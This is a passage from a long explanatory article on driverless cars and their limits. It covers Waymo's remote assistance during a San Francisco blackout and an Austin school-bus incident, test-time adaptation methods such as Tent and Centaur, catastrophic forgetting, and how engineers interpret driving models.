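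A person who drove the car remotely could react sooner, but video takes time to travel. At that speed, the car travels 7 metres during a delay of a quarter of a second, and a dropped connection could leave nobody in control. Delays and dropped connections are good reasons to have the car drive itself, but they also limit what a helper can do when it is stuck. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a Waymo that was in the way at the scene of a shooting in Austin. A police officer had to get in and drive it away.

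If no advice comes in time, or the system can't use it, a Level 4 car is supposed to bring itself to a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition. SAE International's standard allows the car to leave the traffic lanes, return to a depot or stop in its current path, depending on what has gone wrong.

"Minimal" therefore describes the best result available, which can still be bad. Stopping on a quiet street gives everyone more time, but stopping in a fast lane just after a bend creates an obstacle that other drivers don't expect. A shoulder is usually better than a lane, but a construction zone may have no shoulder, or people may be working on it. Stopping may also be unwise when the hazard is next to the car, as with a lit firework. Software can always keep an escape path ready so that it doesn't have to search for one in an emergency.

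A stopped car can also endanger people elsewhere by blocking an ambulance. In a letter of 8 July 2026 reported by The Star, Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, described "a clear pattern" of automated vehicles interfering with police, firefighters and paramedics. He rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases.

During the traffic break on Interstate 280, all the other traffic was moving slowly, so the Waymo could easily have matched its speed and stayed in the queue while a helper assessed the situation. The published accounts don't report whether the car sent a request for advice, and if it didn't, a faster helper would have made no difference.

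### When a thousand cars ask at once

The number of helpers that a company needs depends on how often the cars ask and how long each answer takes:

*helpers busy on average = number of cars × requests per car per hour × seconds per request ÷ 3,600*

Suppose that 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds. They keep about 8 helpers busy, and a company might have 20 on duty to cover busy moments and breaks. If something unusual then happens across the city, each car might ask every five minutes, with harder questions that take 60 seconds. The fleet would then need 200 helpers, because the cars ask 12 times as often and each answer takes twice as long.

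With only 20 helpers, the cars spend most of their time waiting. Together, the helpers can answer 20 requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer about once every 50 minutes. A car drives for five of those minutes, spends one with a helper, and waits for the other 44. At any moment, about 880 cars are stopped in the city, waiting for a helper.

False alarms also use up this capacity. If each of the 1,000 cars raised six false alarms an hour, and each alarm took 30 seconds to handle, they would occupy 50 helpers on an ordinary day. A developer who sets the detector to call for help at any sign of trouble has to hire enough helpers to handle the extra calls, or accept long waits for the cars that do need help.

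On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went out. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in requests, and the backlog delayed some of the answers. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

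Waymo introduced these checks early on as a precaution and says they worked in smaller outages. They were reasonable for one car at one broken traffic light, but they became a problem in a blackout because hundreds of cars request help at the same time and the number of helpers doesn't increase.

The spike mattered more than the total. If each of those 7,000 crossings had needed a minute of a helper's time, spread evenly over 11 hours, about 11 helpers would have been enough. If half of the crossings had fallen within a single hour, that hour would have required 58. The real load could have been lower, since many crossings needed no confirmation, or higher, since stuck cars may have sent repeated requests.

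Waymo told city supervisors in March 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Even if all 70 were on duty at once and each request took half a minute, they could answer only 8,400 requests an hour. That is fewer than three an hour for each of the 3,067 vehicles Waymo had recalled in December. The assistants also had to cover Waymo's other cities.

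SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, puts the number of stalled robotaxis at more than 1,500, but according to a filing by Waymo, only 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Many of the cars probably stalled more than once, which would explain the difference. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* describes nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, which would be about two per car.

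Fortune (2025) reports that some of these cars stopped in the middle of an intersection, where other drivers had to swerve round them. SFCTA says that people had to retrieve at least 63 by hand. Three got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance lost 40 minutes. The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for police and firefighters, so the city had trouble reporting cars that were in the way. According to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*, city officials got through only after the mayor called Waymo personally.

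Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the outage itself. Human drivers also had to get through dark intersections, but they didn't need permission from one small group of people. A commentary from Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so helpers may have needed to free particular cars first rather than answer requests in the order they arrived. Waymo later told the supervisors that it had created a system for ranking problems by urgency.

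The company eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over. It then began sending the fleet information about regional outages so that the cars could cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should shorten the queue next time, but it also leaves more decisions to the software, which may have to handle a more difficult situation than a simple four-way stop. Police officers directed traffic by hand at some intersections during the outage, and five months later a Waymo crashed after losing sight of an officer directing traffic the same way.

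### The fireworks on 4 July

Waymo prepared for the following summer's fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. According to The Star, it sent an employee to the city's Emergency Operations Center, limited where people could hail its cars, and had a team that could take manual control of stuck vehicles. More than 100,000 people came to the waterfront, and reports of stalled Waymos began more than two hours before the show.

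Some drivers were stuck behind the robotaxis for more than three hours. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) includes a photograph of a car park near the show that more than 30 Waymos blocked for hours. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a corner where other Waymos lined up behind a disabled one. People further back slowly realised that these cars were not going to move and overtook them one by one. Sam Gebler, who leads the city's firefighters' union, told KQED that he had seen the same pattern elsewhere. When the first car can't determine what to do, he said, the cars behind it turn into "paperweights".

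Waymo told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures were part of the cause. In other statements it cited extreme congestion and "a number of factors", and it accepts that its cars contributed. Waymo did not blame a backlog of requests in any of these statements, so this was not necessarily a repeat of the blackout.

More helpers might not have solved the problem, because several cars ran out of battery in the jam and tow trucks couldn't get through to them. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that some removals took three to four hours. A helper can propose a path to a car that has power and somewhere to go, but these cars had neither. Somebody needed to keep them out of the area or bring them home while traffic was still moving.

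The city tried this in October for Fleet Week, an annual air show and naval event. It kept robotaxis out of much of the northern waterfront from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. on three days, while still allowing ordinary taxis. An official quoted in KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* says the city based the restriction on "lessons learned" in July. Restrictions like this work for scheduled events but can't be planned for a power cut or an earthquake.

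### A wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle detected that it needed help, stopped in time and got a quick reply, but still did the wrong thing, according to preliminary findings from the NTSB.

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The road has two lanes in each direction and no divider, so Texas law required traffic on both sides to stop. An empty Waymo heading east in the lane nearest the centre was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the other westbound lane.

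The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car went past in the lane to its right. A helper in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the NTSB's findings, because the agency has not yet determined a probable cause. The helper's answer was wrong, but nobody has published the reason. The helper may have looked during the dark part of the strobing lights' cycle, had a poor picture, or answered too quickly. Each explanation would call for a different remedy.

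It is also unclear why the software needed a person's help, since it had stopped correctly and Waymo had issued its recall over school buses a month earlier. The other drivers passing the bus may have made things worse. Copying the surrounding traffic would have worked in the traffic break on Interstate 280, but here it would have led the Waymo past the bus even sooner.

Koopman says a car cannot correct some of a helper's mistakes. If the helper gives the wrong answer about whether a traffic light is red, the car can't be expected to detect the error before it accelerates. A school bus is an easier case because the car can wait and check.

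Suppose the software had estimated an 80% chance that the signals were active, and that helpers answer this kind of question wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is:

*(0.8 × 0.02) ÷ (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98) = 7.5%*

That is far too high for the car to drive past a bus that is loading children. A second "No" from another helper would reduce it to about 0.2% if the two made their mistakes independently, but they might not if both were looking at the same unclear picture. A safer rule would be for the car to stay put as long as the software detects an extended stop arm, whatever the helper says. If the software is wrong about the arm, the car loses about a minute, and a helper can look again.

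The rule wouldn't work everywhere. If the software mistook a sign on a parked van for a stop arm, the car could wait there for hours, and helpers are there partly to overrule such errors. The developer has to decide in advance which of the helpers' answers a car may act on immediately and which need a second check, based on how much harm a wrong answer could do.

### What the companies disclosed to the Senate

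In early 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox about their remote staff. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* summarises what he published that spring. None of the companies would disclose how often its staff intervene. Only Waymo used staff overseas, and a substantial share of its remote workforce had no US driving licence. The connection delay between car and helper varied widely, and each company had set its own limit for a safe delay.

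Waymo has responded to concern about its overseas staff by saying that they assist the cars and do not drive them. According to Asian Journal, its executives told a Senate hearing that people in the United States and the Philippines respond to requests from the cars in specific situations. Axios reports that the company gave Markey the same explanation by letter.

The reply is fair about steering, since a quarter-second delay matters much less to someone answering a question than to someone holding a wheel. But in Austin, a helper's one-word answer was enough to send a stationary car past a school bus that was loading. A person whose answer can do that is making a safety decision, whatever their job title, and Koopman wants companies to train, qualify and monitor helpers accordingly.

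Helpers' locations and licences are weaker evidence of a problem. The helper who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan, where drivers also have to stop for school buses. A test of whether helpers recognise school buses, hand signals and police blockades would be better evidence of their fitness for the job than where they live.

The missing intervention rate is more serious. Waymo also declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors how many remote operators it has for each car in its fleet. Without the number of requests, the time each one takes and the number of operators on duty, nobody outside the company can work out how long the cars would wait in the next blackout. Without a count of wrong answers, nobody can tell whether the one in Austin was isolated or one of many.

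## Why the vehicle does not learn on the spot

When a remote helper is slow or gives a wrong answer, a driverless car can rely only on its own software. A person in a strange situation is often alone too, but can work out what the situation is for, as Hogan did in his first traffic break. People can also copy other drivers or slow down to think. They remember what happened, so the second traffic break is easier than the first.

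### How well people handle surprises

Drivers take longer to brake when something surprises them. In a review published in 2000, Marc Green concluded that they take about 0.7 seconds when they expect to brake, about 1.25 seconds when responding to a common signal such as the brake lights of the car ahead, and about 1.5 seconds when something unexpectedly enters their path. At 65 mph, the surprised driver's extra 0.8 seconds adds 23 metres to the stopping distance.

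Drivers can also miss things they aren't looking for. In a 2007 experiment by Steven Most and Robert Astur, people in a driving simulator followed arrows of one colour, yellow or blue, through several intersections. Then a motorcycle swerved into their path. About 7% hit it when it matched the colour of their arrows, compared with 36% when it was the other colour.

Copying other drivers doesn't help when they are wrong, as were those who passed the school bus in Austin. People also misjudge floods. According to the National Weather Service, more than half of American flood drownings happen when someone drives into dangerous water.

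People can learn very quickly from a surprise. In 2013, Mikael Ljung Aust and two colleagues had drivers in a simulator follow a car that suddenly braked hard. A collision warning made no difference the first time, but it helped a great deal when the researchers repeated the event, because drivers had learned what it meant and reacted to it directly. Other skills take much longer to learn. Canadian researchers led by Dan Mayhew found that new drivers' crash rate fell by about 40% over their first seven months.

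### Two collisions with the same truck

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the tow truck was driving straight along a shared turn lane in the middle of the road, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to its right. A driverless Waymo came up behind in that lane, and the Waymo's front left corner hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup.

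Both cars were empty and nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) explains that the software wrongly predicted how the pickup would move because the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed in different directions. Waymo doesn't say what the prediction was, but it may have been that the pickup would travel the way it was pointing. At 25 mph, a vehicle moving at 10 degrees to the road would shift almost 2 metres sideways every second and soon leave its lane. The pickup didn't shift sideways, so the same prediction would have been wrong again a second later.

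The collisions led to Waymo's first recall, in February 2024, according to The Independent's *Driverless Waymo taxis blocked from working in new cities after accidents* (2024). The recall covered 444 vehicles, all of which had new software by 12 January, a month after the collisions.

A second human driver would not have known about the first one's bump either, but would probably have noticed the truck's odd angle and kept back. The two Waymos, however, ran software with the same fault. If the first Waymo had met the truck again that afternoon, its weights would have been the same as before.

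### Replanning, reasoning and changing the weights

Driverless cars already correct themselves by replanning. If a cyclist pulls out, the car chooses another path. Replanning lets the car respond to changes in the scene, but it doesn't help when the software misinterprets the scene. In Phoenix, each time the car replanned, it could have updated the pickup's position and then repeated the wrong prediction.

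A car could also use general knowledge to reason about what is in front of it, still without changing any weights. Yu and colleagues give the example of an intersection without signals, where a language model could look up the right-of-way rule and apply it. In dense traffic, the model could judge from a neighbouring car's movements whether its driver will make room. The conclusion lasts only as long as the car keeps it in memory, and the car's actions may not match the reasoning it states.

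Of the three, test-time adaptation comes closest to learning on the spot, because it updates the model during use from incoming unlabelled data. No robotaxi company is known to do this on public roads, so the evidence comes from research.

### How Tent adapts a network without the right answers

A car on the road has no right answers to learn from, so Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, used the network's own confidence instead. They measured it by entropy:

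*H = −Σ p log p*

Here *p* is the probability the network assigns to each label, and the sum runs over all the labels. The entropy *H* is zero when one label has all the probability, and highest when every label is equally likely. Wang and colleagues found that predictions with low entropy were more often correct, and that damaging the images raised the entropy.

Tent adjusts a network's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a standard range. It works like this:

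1. The network receives a batch of unlabelled images, for example 64 of them.
2. In each normalisation layer, the program calculates the average *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of every feature over this batch. It uses them instead of the values from training to compute *x̄ = (x − μ) ÷ σ*.
3. The layer then scales and shifts the result: *x′ = γx̄ + β*.
4. The network predicts a label for each image, and the program calculates the average entropy.
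5. The program changes *γ* and *β* slightly in the direction that lowers the entropy. These make up less than 1% of the network's adjustable numbers, and all the others stay fixed.
6. The network uses the new *γ* and *β* for the next batch.

Step 2 helps in fog, for example. Suppose a feature that measures brightness had an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in training, and these change to 14 and 2 in fog. With the training values, an ordinary patch of foggy road scores (14 − 10) ÷ 4 = 1, as if it were unusually bright. With the new values it scores 0, so the later layers can treat it as ordinary road.

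On small photographs with severe artificial damage, Tent cut the error rate from 40.8% to 14.3%. Recalculating the averages and standard deviations (step 2) alone cut it to 17.3%, nearly nine-tenths of the improvement. Lowering the entropy accounted for the rest.

Tent can also make a network less accurate when most of the network's predictions are wrong, because it uses those predictions to correct the network. A network trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographs of house numbers had an error rate of 71.3% without adaptation and 79.8% with Tent.

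### How adaptation can strengthen a mistake

Suppose a network gives an 80% probability that a patrol car is changing lanes and a 20% probability that it is blocking the road. The patrol car is in fact blocking the road. Let *p* be the probability of "changing lanes" and *d* the difference between the two labels' scores before softmax. The entropy falls as *d* rises, at a rate of *d × p × (1 − p)*. If the program raises *d* by that amount each time, the probabilities change as follows:

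| Updates | Changing lanes | Blocking the road | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 83% | 17% | 0.45 |
| 5 | 92% | 8% | 0.28 |

The network has improved by Tent's measure, entropy, but it is now more confident in the wrong answer. The probability it gives the right answer would have to rise through 50%, where entropy peaks at 0.69, so a program that only lowers entropy will not correct the mistake.

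Wang and colleagues recognised that, for a single image, the program can always lower the entropy by giving all the probability to the label that is already most likely. They therefore used batches of varied images that share the same *γ* and *β*. A car's camera doesn't provide that variety, because at ten frames a second, a batch of 64 images could be 6.4 seconds of the same patrol car.

Later methods try to choose which images to learn from. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) notes that adapting to high-entropy images can hurt performance, and that errors may build up over successive updates. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes one method, EATA, that skips any image whose entropy is above a limit. This removes images the network is uncertain about, but a confident mistake has low entropy, so the network still learns from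 it. Another method in the survey, AUTO, raises the entropy for unknown objects instead of lowering it. That would help with the patrol car if the software could detect that the scene was unfamiliar, which is often the difficulty.

Tent is best suited to changes in the car's camera images, such as those caused by fog or a dirty lens. In a traffic break, the images are ordinary and only the right response is different. Unlabelled images alone contain little information about how the car should respond.

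### Adapting a planner at a roundabout

Driving software has to choose a path as well as label objects. *Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) adapts a planner that scores each of 8,192 possible paths and takes the best one. Many of these paths are almost identical, so a spread of scores over hundreds of them does not necessarily mean that the planner is uncertain.

Centaur deals with this by sorting a sample of the paths into five directions: sharp left, slight left, forward, slight right and sharp right. It adds up the scores in each direction and calculates the entropy of the five shares. The entropy is zero if one direction has the whole score and 1.61 if all five are equal. For each frame, Centaur calculates a change to the weights that would lower this entropy. It then averages the changes from the last four frames and applies the average in one update. Separate hardware can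 do most of this work while the car keeps driving.

In one test scene, the original planner entered a roundabout by turning slightly left, toward oncoming traffic. That path had a high score, although similar paths had low ones. After the update, the planner chose a slight right turn and avoided a collision.

The researchers tested Centaur on NAVSIM, which uses recordings of real traffic. The planner proposes a path for the next four seconds, and a program scores it for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. Centaur raised the planner's score from 90.3 to 92.6 out of 100, closing about half of the gap to the human drivers in the recordings, who scored 94.8. A conventional fallback, which switches to a preset safe path when the planner is uncertain, scored only about 65. The fallback had fewer collisions than the original planner, but the car hardly moved.

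A simpler measure of entropy, without the five directions, reached 91.8, so most of the gain did not depend on them. The result may also be somewhat too favourable, because Centaur's sampling gives priority to paths with a high average score on the test set, and a car on an unfamiliar road would have no such scores.

The five directions would also be of little use in a traffic break. Staying behind the patrol cars and driving past them could both count as "forward", so the planner's uncertainty between the two might not raise the entropy.

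### Checking the plan against what happened

Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* that heavy image noise raised the collision rate of a driving model called UniAD from 0.29% to 0.95%, and that Tent reversed only 1.5% of that increase.

Their own method, published in November 2026, adds a second signal. Suppose that a moment ago the model planned for the car to be 5 metres further on by now. The program checks where the car actually is and combines the error with the entropy of the perception outputs:

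*total = entropy + λ × (distance between planned and actual position)²*

The researchers set *λ* to 1. To lower this total, the program adjusts the scales and shifts in some of the normalisation layers, keeping the new values close to a running average of recent ones. It then recalculates the earlier plan with the new values and undoes the update unless the plan matches the car's actual movement better than before. The paper reports that the program changes 0.11% of the model on average, but its parameter counts give about 0.01%.

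Fang and colleagues tested six models on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives, with heavy noise added to the images. On average, the method recovered 30% of the loss in collision performance and 36% of the loss in path accuracy. UniAD's collision rate fell from 0.95% to 0.72%. On NAVSIM, where the program could make only one update before each plan, the method recovered an average of 9.3% of the loss.

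Most of the tests used artificial noise, fog or snow, but one used a real change of location. The researchers trained a model on drives in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where people drive on the other side of the road. In the One-North district, adaptation reduced the collision rate from 0.45% to 0.25%, which is a worthwhile gain but still well above the 0.01% rate in Boston.

These results have a weakness when applied to driverless cars, because people drove the cars that recorded nuScenes. The "actual position" in the formula is therefore where a human driver chose to go, so the model in effect learns from a human driver after every plan. A driverless car would compare its plan with its own movement. If it planned to pass a patrol car and then did so, the two would match, and the second signal would show no error.

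The researchers also let adapted models control a car in a simulator called Bench2Drive, over ten routes with noisy images. The overall driving score improved for all five models. One model collided on four routes instead of seven, but another still collided on eight. When the researchers tried several configurations, they reported the one with the best score, so the reported gains are probably somewhat too high.

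### A correcting layer around a fixed model

*AutoAgent0* (October 2026) adds a layer of software around the driving model without changing the model's weights. This layer first compares camera and lidar data to find objects that the model may have missed or falsely detected. It then uses fixed rules to check each path that the model proposes for collisions, road boundaries and progress. If every path fails, a large model trained on text and images analyses the scene and picks one of fifteen manoeuvres, such as waiting, reversing or going round an obstacle. The layer calculates an exact path for that manoeuvre and checks it by the same rules. If the path fails, the layer gives the large model the reason and lets it choose again, and the car brakes if no path passes.

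The tests took place entirely in simulation. On Fail2Drive, a set of routes that includes unusual events, the layer raised the success rate of a driving model called SparseDriveV2 from 63.4% to 83.4%. The researchers added the parts one at a time:

| Version | Success rate | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With rule checks, braking if every path fails | 60.0% | 0.095 |
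| With corrections to the scene as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |

Checking and braking prevented most of the collisions but left more cars stuck. Adding recovery manoeuvres got many of them moving again, but this version had nearly three times as many collisions as the one that only braked. Some of the improvement came from better information. SparseDriveV2 uses only cameras, while the added layer also has lidar and detectors that the researchers trained to find pedestrians and obstacles.

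Even with the layer, cars often stopped for good when there was too little room to get past an obstacle. The success rate rose to 90.3% when the researchers gave the layer perfect information about the scene, so perception errors caused many of the remaining failures. In one run, a smaller language model got a blocking vehicle's motion wrong. It made the car creep forward, swerve left and creep forward again, and the run ended with a collision and a timeout.

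Slow responses are the main obstacle to using this on a road. The three large models timed in *AutoAgent0* had median response times of 4.4 to 8.9 seconds. The simulator paused while the car waited for a recovery decision, so nothing could hit it in the meantime. At 65 mph, a real car would travel about 136 metres during a typical request to Opus 5, the model used in the main tests. The paper acknowledges that its results therefore do not demonstrate real-time protection.

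A delay of a few seconds matters much less once a car has stopped, and a remote helper may take longer than that. But the layer is designed to get a stuck car moving again, which is the wrong thing to do in a traffic break. Its large model would have to recognise the police operation and have the car wait. Even if it did, the layer starts each route with an empty memory, so the model would have to recognise the situation again on a later route.

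### Too little feedback and too few examples

Tent and Centaur reward a model for being confident because they don't have the correct answers. The best counterargument is that some answers become available soon afterwards. Whenever the software predicts where another vehicle will be in a second, it can check the prediction a second later. In Phoenix, its predictions of the pickup's movement were presumably wrong again and again. A program that counted such errors could have stopped relying on the predictions and assumed that the pickup would stay in the lane, without any change to the model's weights.

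If a car gets past the police during a traffic break without hitting anything, no sensor reading shows that it should have stayed back. On Interstate 280, the closest thing to a correction was a patrol car swerving into the gap, and the software would have had to understand what the swerve meant. A remote helper could tell the car what to do, but helpers can be wrong. Learning from the one in Austin would have taught the car to pass a school bus that was loading students.

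Even if the car receives the right answer, a single example fits many lessons. After one traffic break, a car might learn to stay behind police cars, to stay behind any row of slow cars, or to crawl along that stretch of Interstate 280. Hogan could pick the right lesson because he already knew what police officers do. An update to the weights won't reliably favor that lesson unless the model already contains that knowledge. A small update will leave the car's behavior almost unchanged, while a large one may make it hang back in every traffic jam.

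One way around this is to store the example without changing the weights. In 2023, Licheng Wen and colleagues described DiLu, a system in which a language model drives in a simple simulator and keeps a written record of past situations. In a new scene, it looks up the most similar ones. After a mistake, it records a corrected decision. An engineer can read the record and delete a bad entry, whereas a change to the weights is much harder to inspect and undo. But the system still has to find the right entry, and it may miss it if the two scenes look different, as a police cordon and a row of moving patrol cars do.

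### New learning can erase old skills

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add one to a number, and then to add two. As it learned to add two, it quickly lost its ability to add one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same weights contribute to many skills.

For example, suppose a single weight *w* controls how readily a car moves into a gap. The best value is 0.8 in ordinary slow traffic and 0.2 in a traffic break, and the error in each case is the squared distance from the best value. If a car with *w* at 0.8 learns only from a traffic break, *w* falls to 0.2, and the error in slow traffic rises from 0 to 0.36. Ordinary training would use examples of both, so the network would learn to distinguish them, but on the spot the car has only the traffic break to learn from.

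One remedy is to make important weights harder to change. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed adding a penalty to the training error:

*penalty = (λ ÷ 2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²*

Here *θᵢ\** is the old value of a weight, *Fᵢ* estimates how much the old skills depend on it, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. EATA includes a penalty of this kind. When Fang and colleagues removed it, EATA's recovery of collision performance rose only from 31.8% to 32.8%. But each recorded scene lasts only about 20 seconds, which is too short to show much forgetting.

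Fang and colleagues avoid long-term forgetting by restoring the original weights at the end of each scene. They found no sign of short-term damage on average, since their method reduced collisions by 3.4% on clean images. Resetting works well for fog, because the car can adapt again the next time, but it would also erase a lesson about police officers that the car needs to remember.

### The time an update takes

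The calculation itself is fast enough. Fang and colleagues' updates took 19.9 milliseconds per frame on average, although they measured this on powerful data-centre processors. Centaur adds little delay because it calculates its updates in parallel with driving.

Collecting enough evidence takes longer. In tests of Fang and colleagues' method on UniAD, the plans did not improve in the first five frames of a scene. Path accuracy recovered by about 17% in frames 6 to 10 and by 27% in frames 31 to 35. These frames are normally half a second apart, so the first benefit came after about two and a half seconds. That delay is acceptable in a fog bank several miles long, but it is too long when a motorcycle swerves into the car's path.

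Slowing down is still the best response, for cars as for people. A car that leaves more room as soon as its predictions start to fail has more time to adapt, reason or get help. But when the car is confidently wrong, it has no reason to slow down. In the AutoAgent0 tests, one alternative was a monitor that slowed the car when the planner's scores showed uncertainty. In one run, the car hit a pedestrian because the warning didn't last for the three consecutive updates the monitor required.

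### Testing a model that changes itself

Once a car changes its own weights, it is running software that nobody has tested. A thousand cars that adapt separately could end up running a thousand slightly different versions, each with its own failure rate. After the Phoenix collisions, Waymo identified the 444 affected vehicles from the software on each one. If the cars had been changing their own weights, the release number alone would not have shown which of them had the fault.

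Limiting how far the weights can move could spare developers from testing every possible version, but only if the limit covers the total change. Fang and colleagues keep each adjusted value within 0.005 of a running average, but the average itself can move by up to a fifth of that distance, or 0.001, with each frame. A value could therefore be about 0.044 from where it started after 40 frames, and about 1.0 after 1,000. A change of 1.0 would be very large, since scale values in these layers usually start training at 1. The total stays small only because the values are reset at the end of each scene.

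Engineers could also test the updating procedure instead of each set of weights. They would run it on thousands of recorded and simulated drives and look for any sequence of scenes that makes the car drive worse. Fang and colleagues found that adaptation increased the error in some scenes, even though the average error fell. A developer would have to show that such cases are rare and mild, including in situations that nobody has thought to test.

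A stronger safeguard is to let the model change but keep a fixed, separately tested program that can reject its paths. The rule checks in AutoAgent0 can reject paths in this way, although its model is also fixed. Such a program could reliably stop an adapted model from driving into a wall, but it would stop the model from crossing a police line only if its rules covered police lines.

A car can pass on a warning about some hazards without changing any weights. After the first collision in Phoenix, Waymo could in principle have sent its other cars the tow truck's position and an instruction to stay well back. This would have taken seconds, and the warning could have expired once the truck was off the road. The company later began sending its fleet similar information about power cuts. But a warning would have helped the second car only if a person or a program had realised within a few minutes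 that a software fault had caused the light bump, which injured no one, and that the next car could repeat it.

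## Why it is hard to see how the software decided

A driverless car does not learn on the spot, so engineers have to make any lasting correction, and they first need to know why the software chose the wrong manoeuvre. A police officer standing near the car has the simpler question of what it will do next. A regulator needs to know whether a repair has removed the fault. The engineers, the officer and the regulator each have different evidence to work with.

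### What people on the road can see

People outside a driverless car can judge what its software has decided only from the car's movements, its lights and sometimes a message on a display. They cannot look at a driver's face for signs that he or she has understood. Hogan has seen a single trooper hold back six lanes of traffic with one car, which works because the trooper can expect nearly every driver to realize that they should stay back. On Interstate 280, the officers could not tell that the Waymo's software had not interpreted the situation this way until the car moved toward the gap.

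NHTSA's July 2026 letter about emergency scenes concerns the same problem. According to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), the agency had recorded driverless cars failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. A firefighter who sets out flares needs to know whether the next car will stop, but doesn't need to know which part of the software missed them.

People can learn from experience to predict what the cars will do, until a software release changes the cars' behaviour. In the school-bus recall, Waymo told NHTSA that its cars began setting off too early only with the release of 20 August 2025, which reached much of the fleet in mid-September. A bus driver in Austin who had watched Waymos wait properly all summer would have had no sign of the change.

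### What engineers find in the logs

Engineers can see far more, but how much of it they can read depends on the design. Suppose a car tries to pass a patrol car in a traffic break. With invented values, the logs might contain the following:

| Stage | Modular system | End-to-end model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Camera, radar and lidar data | The same |
| In between | Label: car, 97%. Prediction: changing lanes, 88%. Cost of staying back: 7. Cost of passing: 5 | Thousands or millions of numbers without names |
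| Output | A path past the patrol car | The same |

Engineers can use the modular log to find where to start. The label was correct but incomplete, and the software then mistook a deliberate block for a lane change. The NTSB could reconstruct the changing labels in the Tempe crash because Uber's software had produced explicit labels and predicted paths. But the prediction stage is usually a trained network too, so the log shows that the software predicted a lane change and not why.

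In an end-to-end model nothing is secret from the engineers. They have every weight, and they can feed in the same data again and record every number along the way. The trouble is that no single number means "police" or "closed". (A design like the one Waymo has described, with explicit objects inside a large learned model, should be somewhere between the two.)

The simplest way to investigate why the software chose a path is to change the input and run the model again. Engineers could erase the patrol car's flashing lights from the images and check whether the planned path changes. Nobody can run this experiment on a human driver's memory of an incident. But engineers need a good guess about which detail to change, and the edited image may be unlike anything in the training data.

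### Tracing a decision back to the image

Attribution methods try to save engineers the guessing by giving each part of the input a share of the credit for the output. Mukund Sundararajan and two colleagues at Google published a widely used one, integrated gradients, in 2017. It compares the real image *x* with a baseline image *b*, which is often plain black. The program fades from the baseline to the real image in small steps, and at each step it measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output *f*. Then it calculates:

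*credit for pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average sensitivity of f to pixel i during the fade*

The credits add up to *f(x) − f(b)*, the difference between the two outputs. If *f* is how hard the car brakes behind a patrol car, engineers get a picture in which the brightest pixels are the ones that contributed most to the braking.

Such a picture is easy to misread. Suppose braking depends on two cues, flashing lights and weaving, each with a value from 0 to 1. Braking equals their sum, capped at 1. In the real scene both cues are at 1. During the fade they rise together, so braking reaches its maximum halfway and stays there. Each cue affects braking only during the first half of the fade, so it gets a credit of 0.5. An engineer might conclude that the car would brake half as hard without the flashing lights, but weaving alone would still produce full braking.

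In 2024 Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for models that are flexible enough, integrated gradients and several related methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output would respond to a changed input. The results of integrated gradients also depend on the baseline, the image that the input is compared with. California's patrol cars are largely black and white, and with a black baseline *xᵢ − bᵢ* is zero for every purely black pixel, so the black parts of the car get no credit even if the network relied on them. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that a few other attribution methods produced almost the same picture after the network's trained weights were replaced with random ones.

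### Reading the numbers inside the model

Engineers can also look for a particular piece of information inside the network, with a small extra model called a probe. They collect recordings in which police are holding traffic and others in which traffic is merely slow. They run the driving model on both and save its internal features *z* for each recording. Then they train the probe to tell the two groups apart from the features alone:

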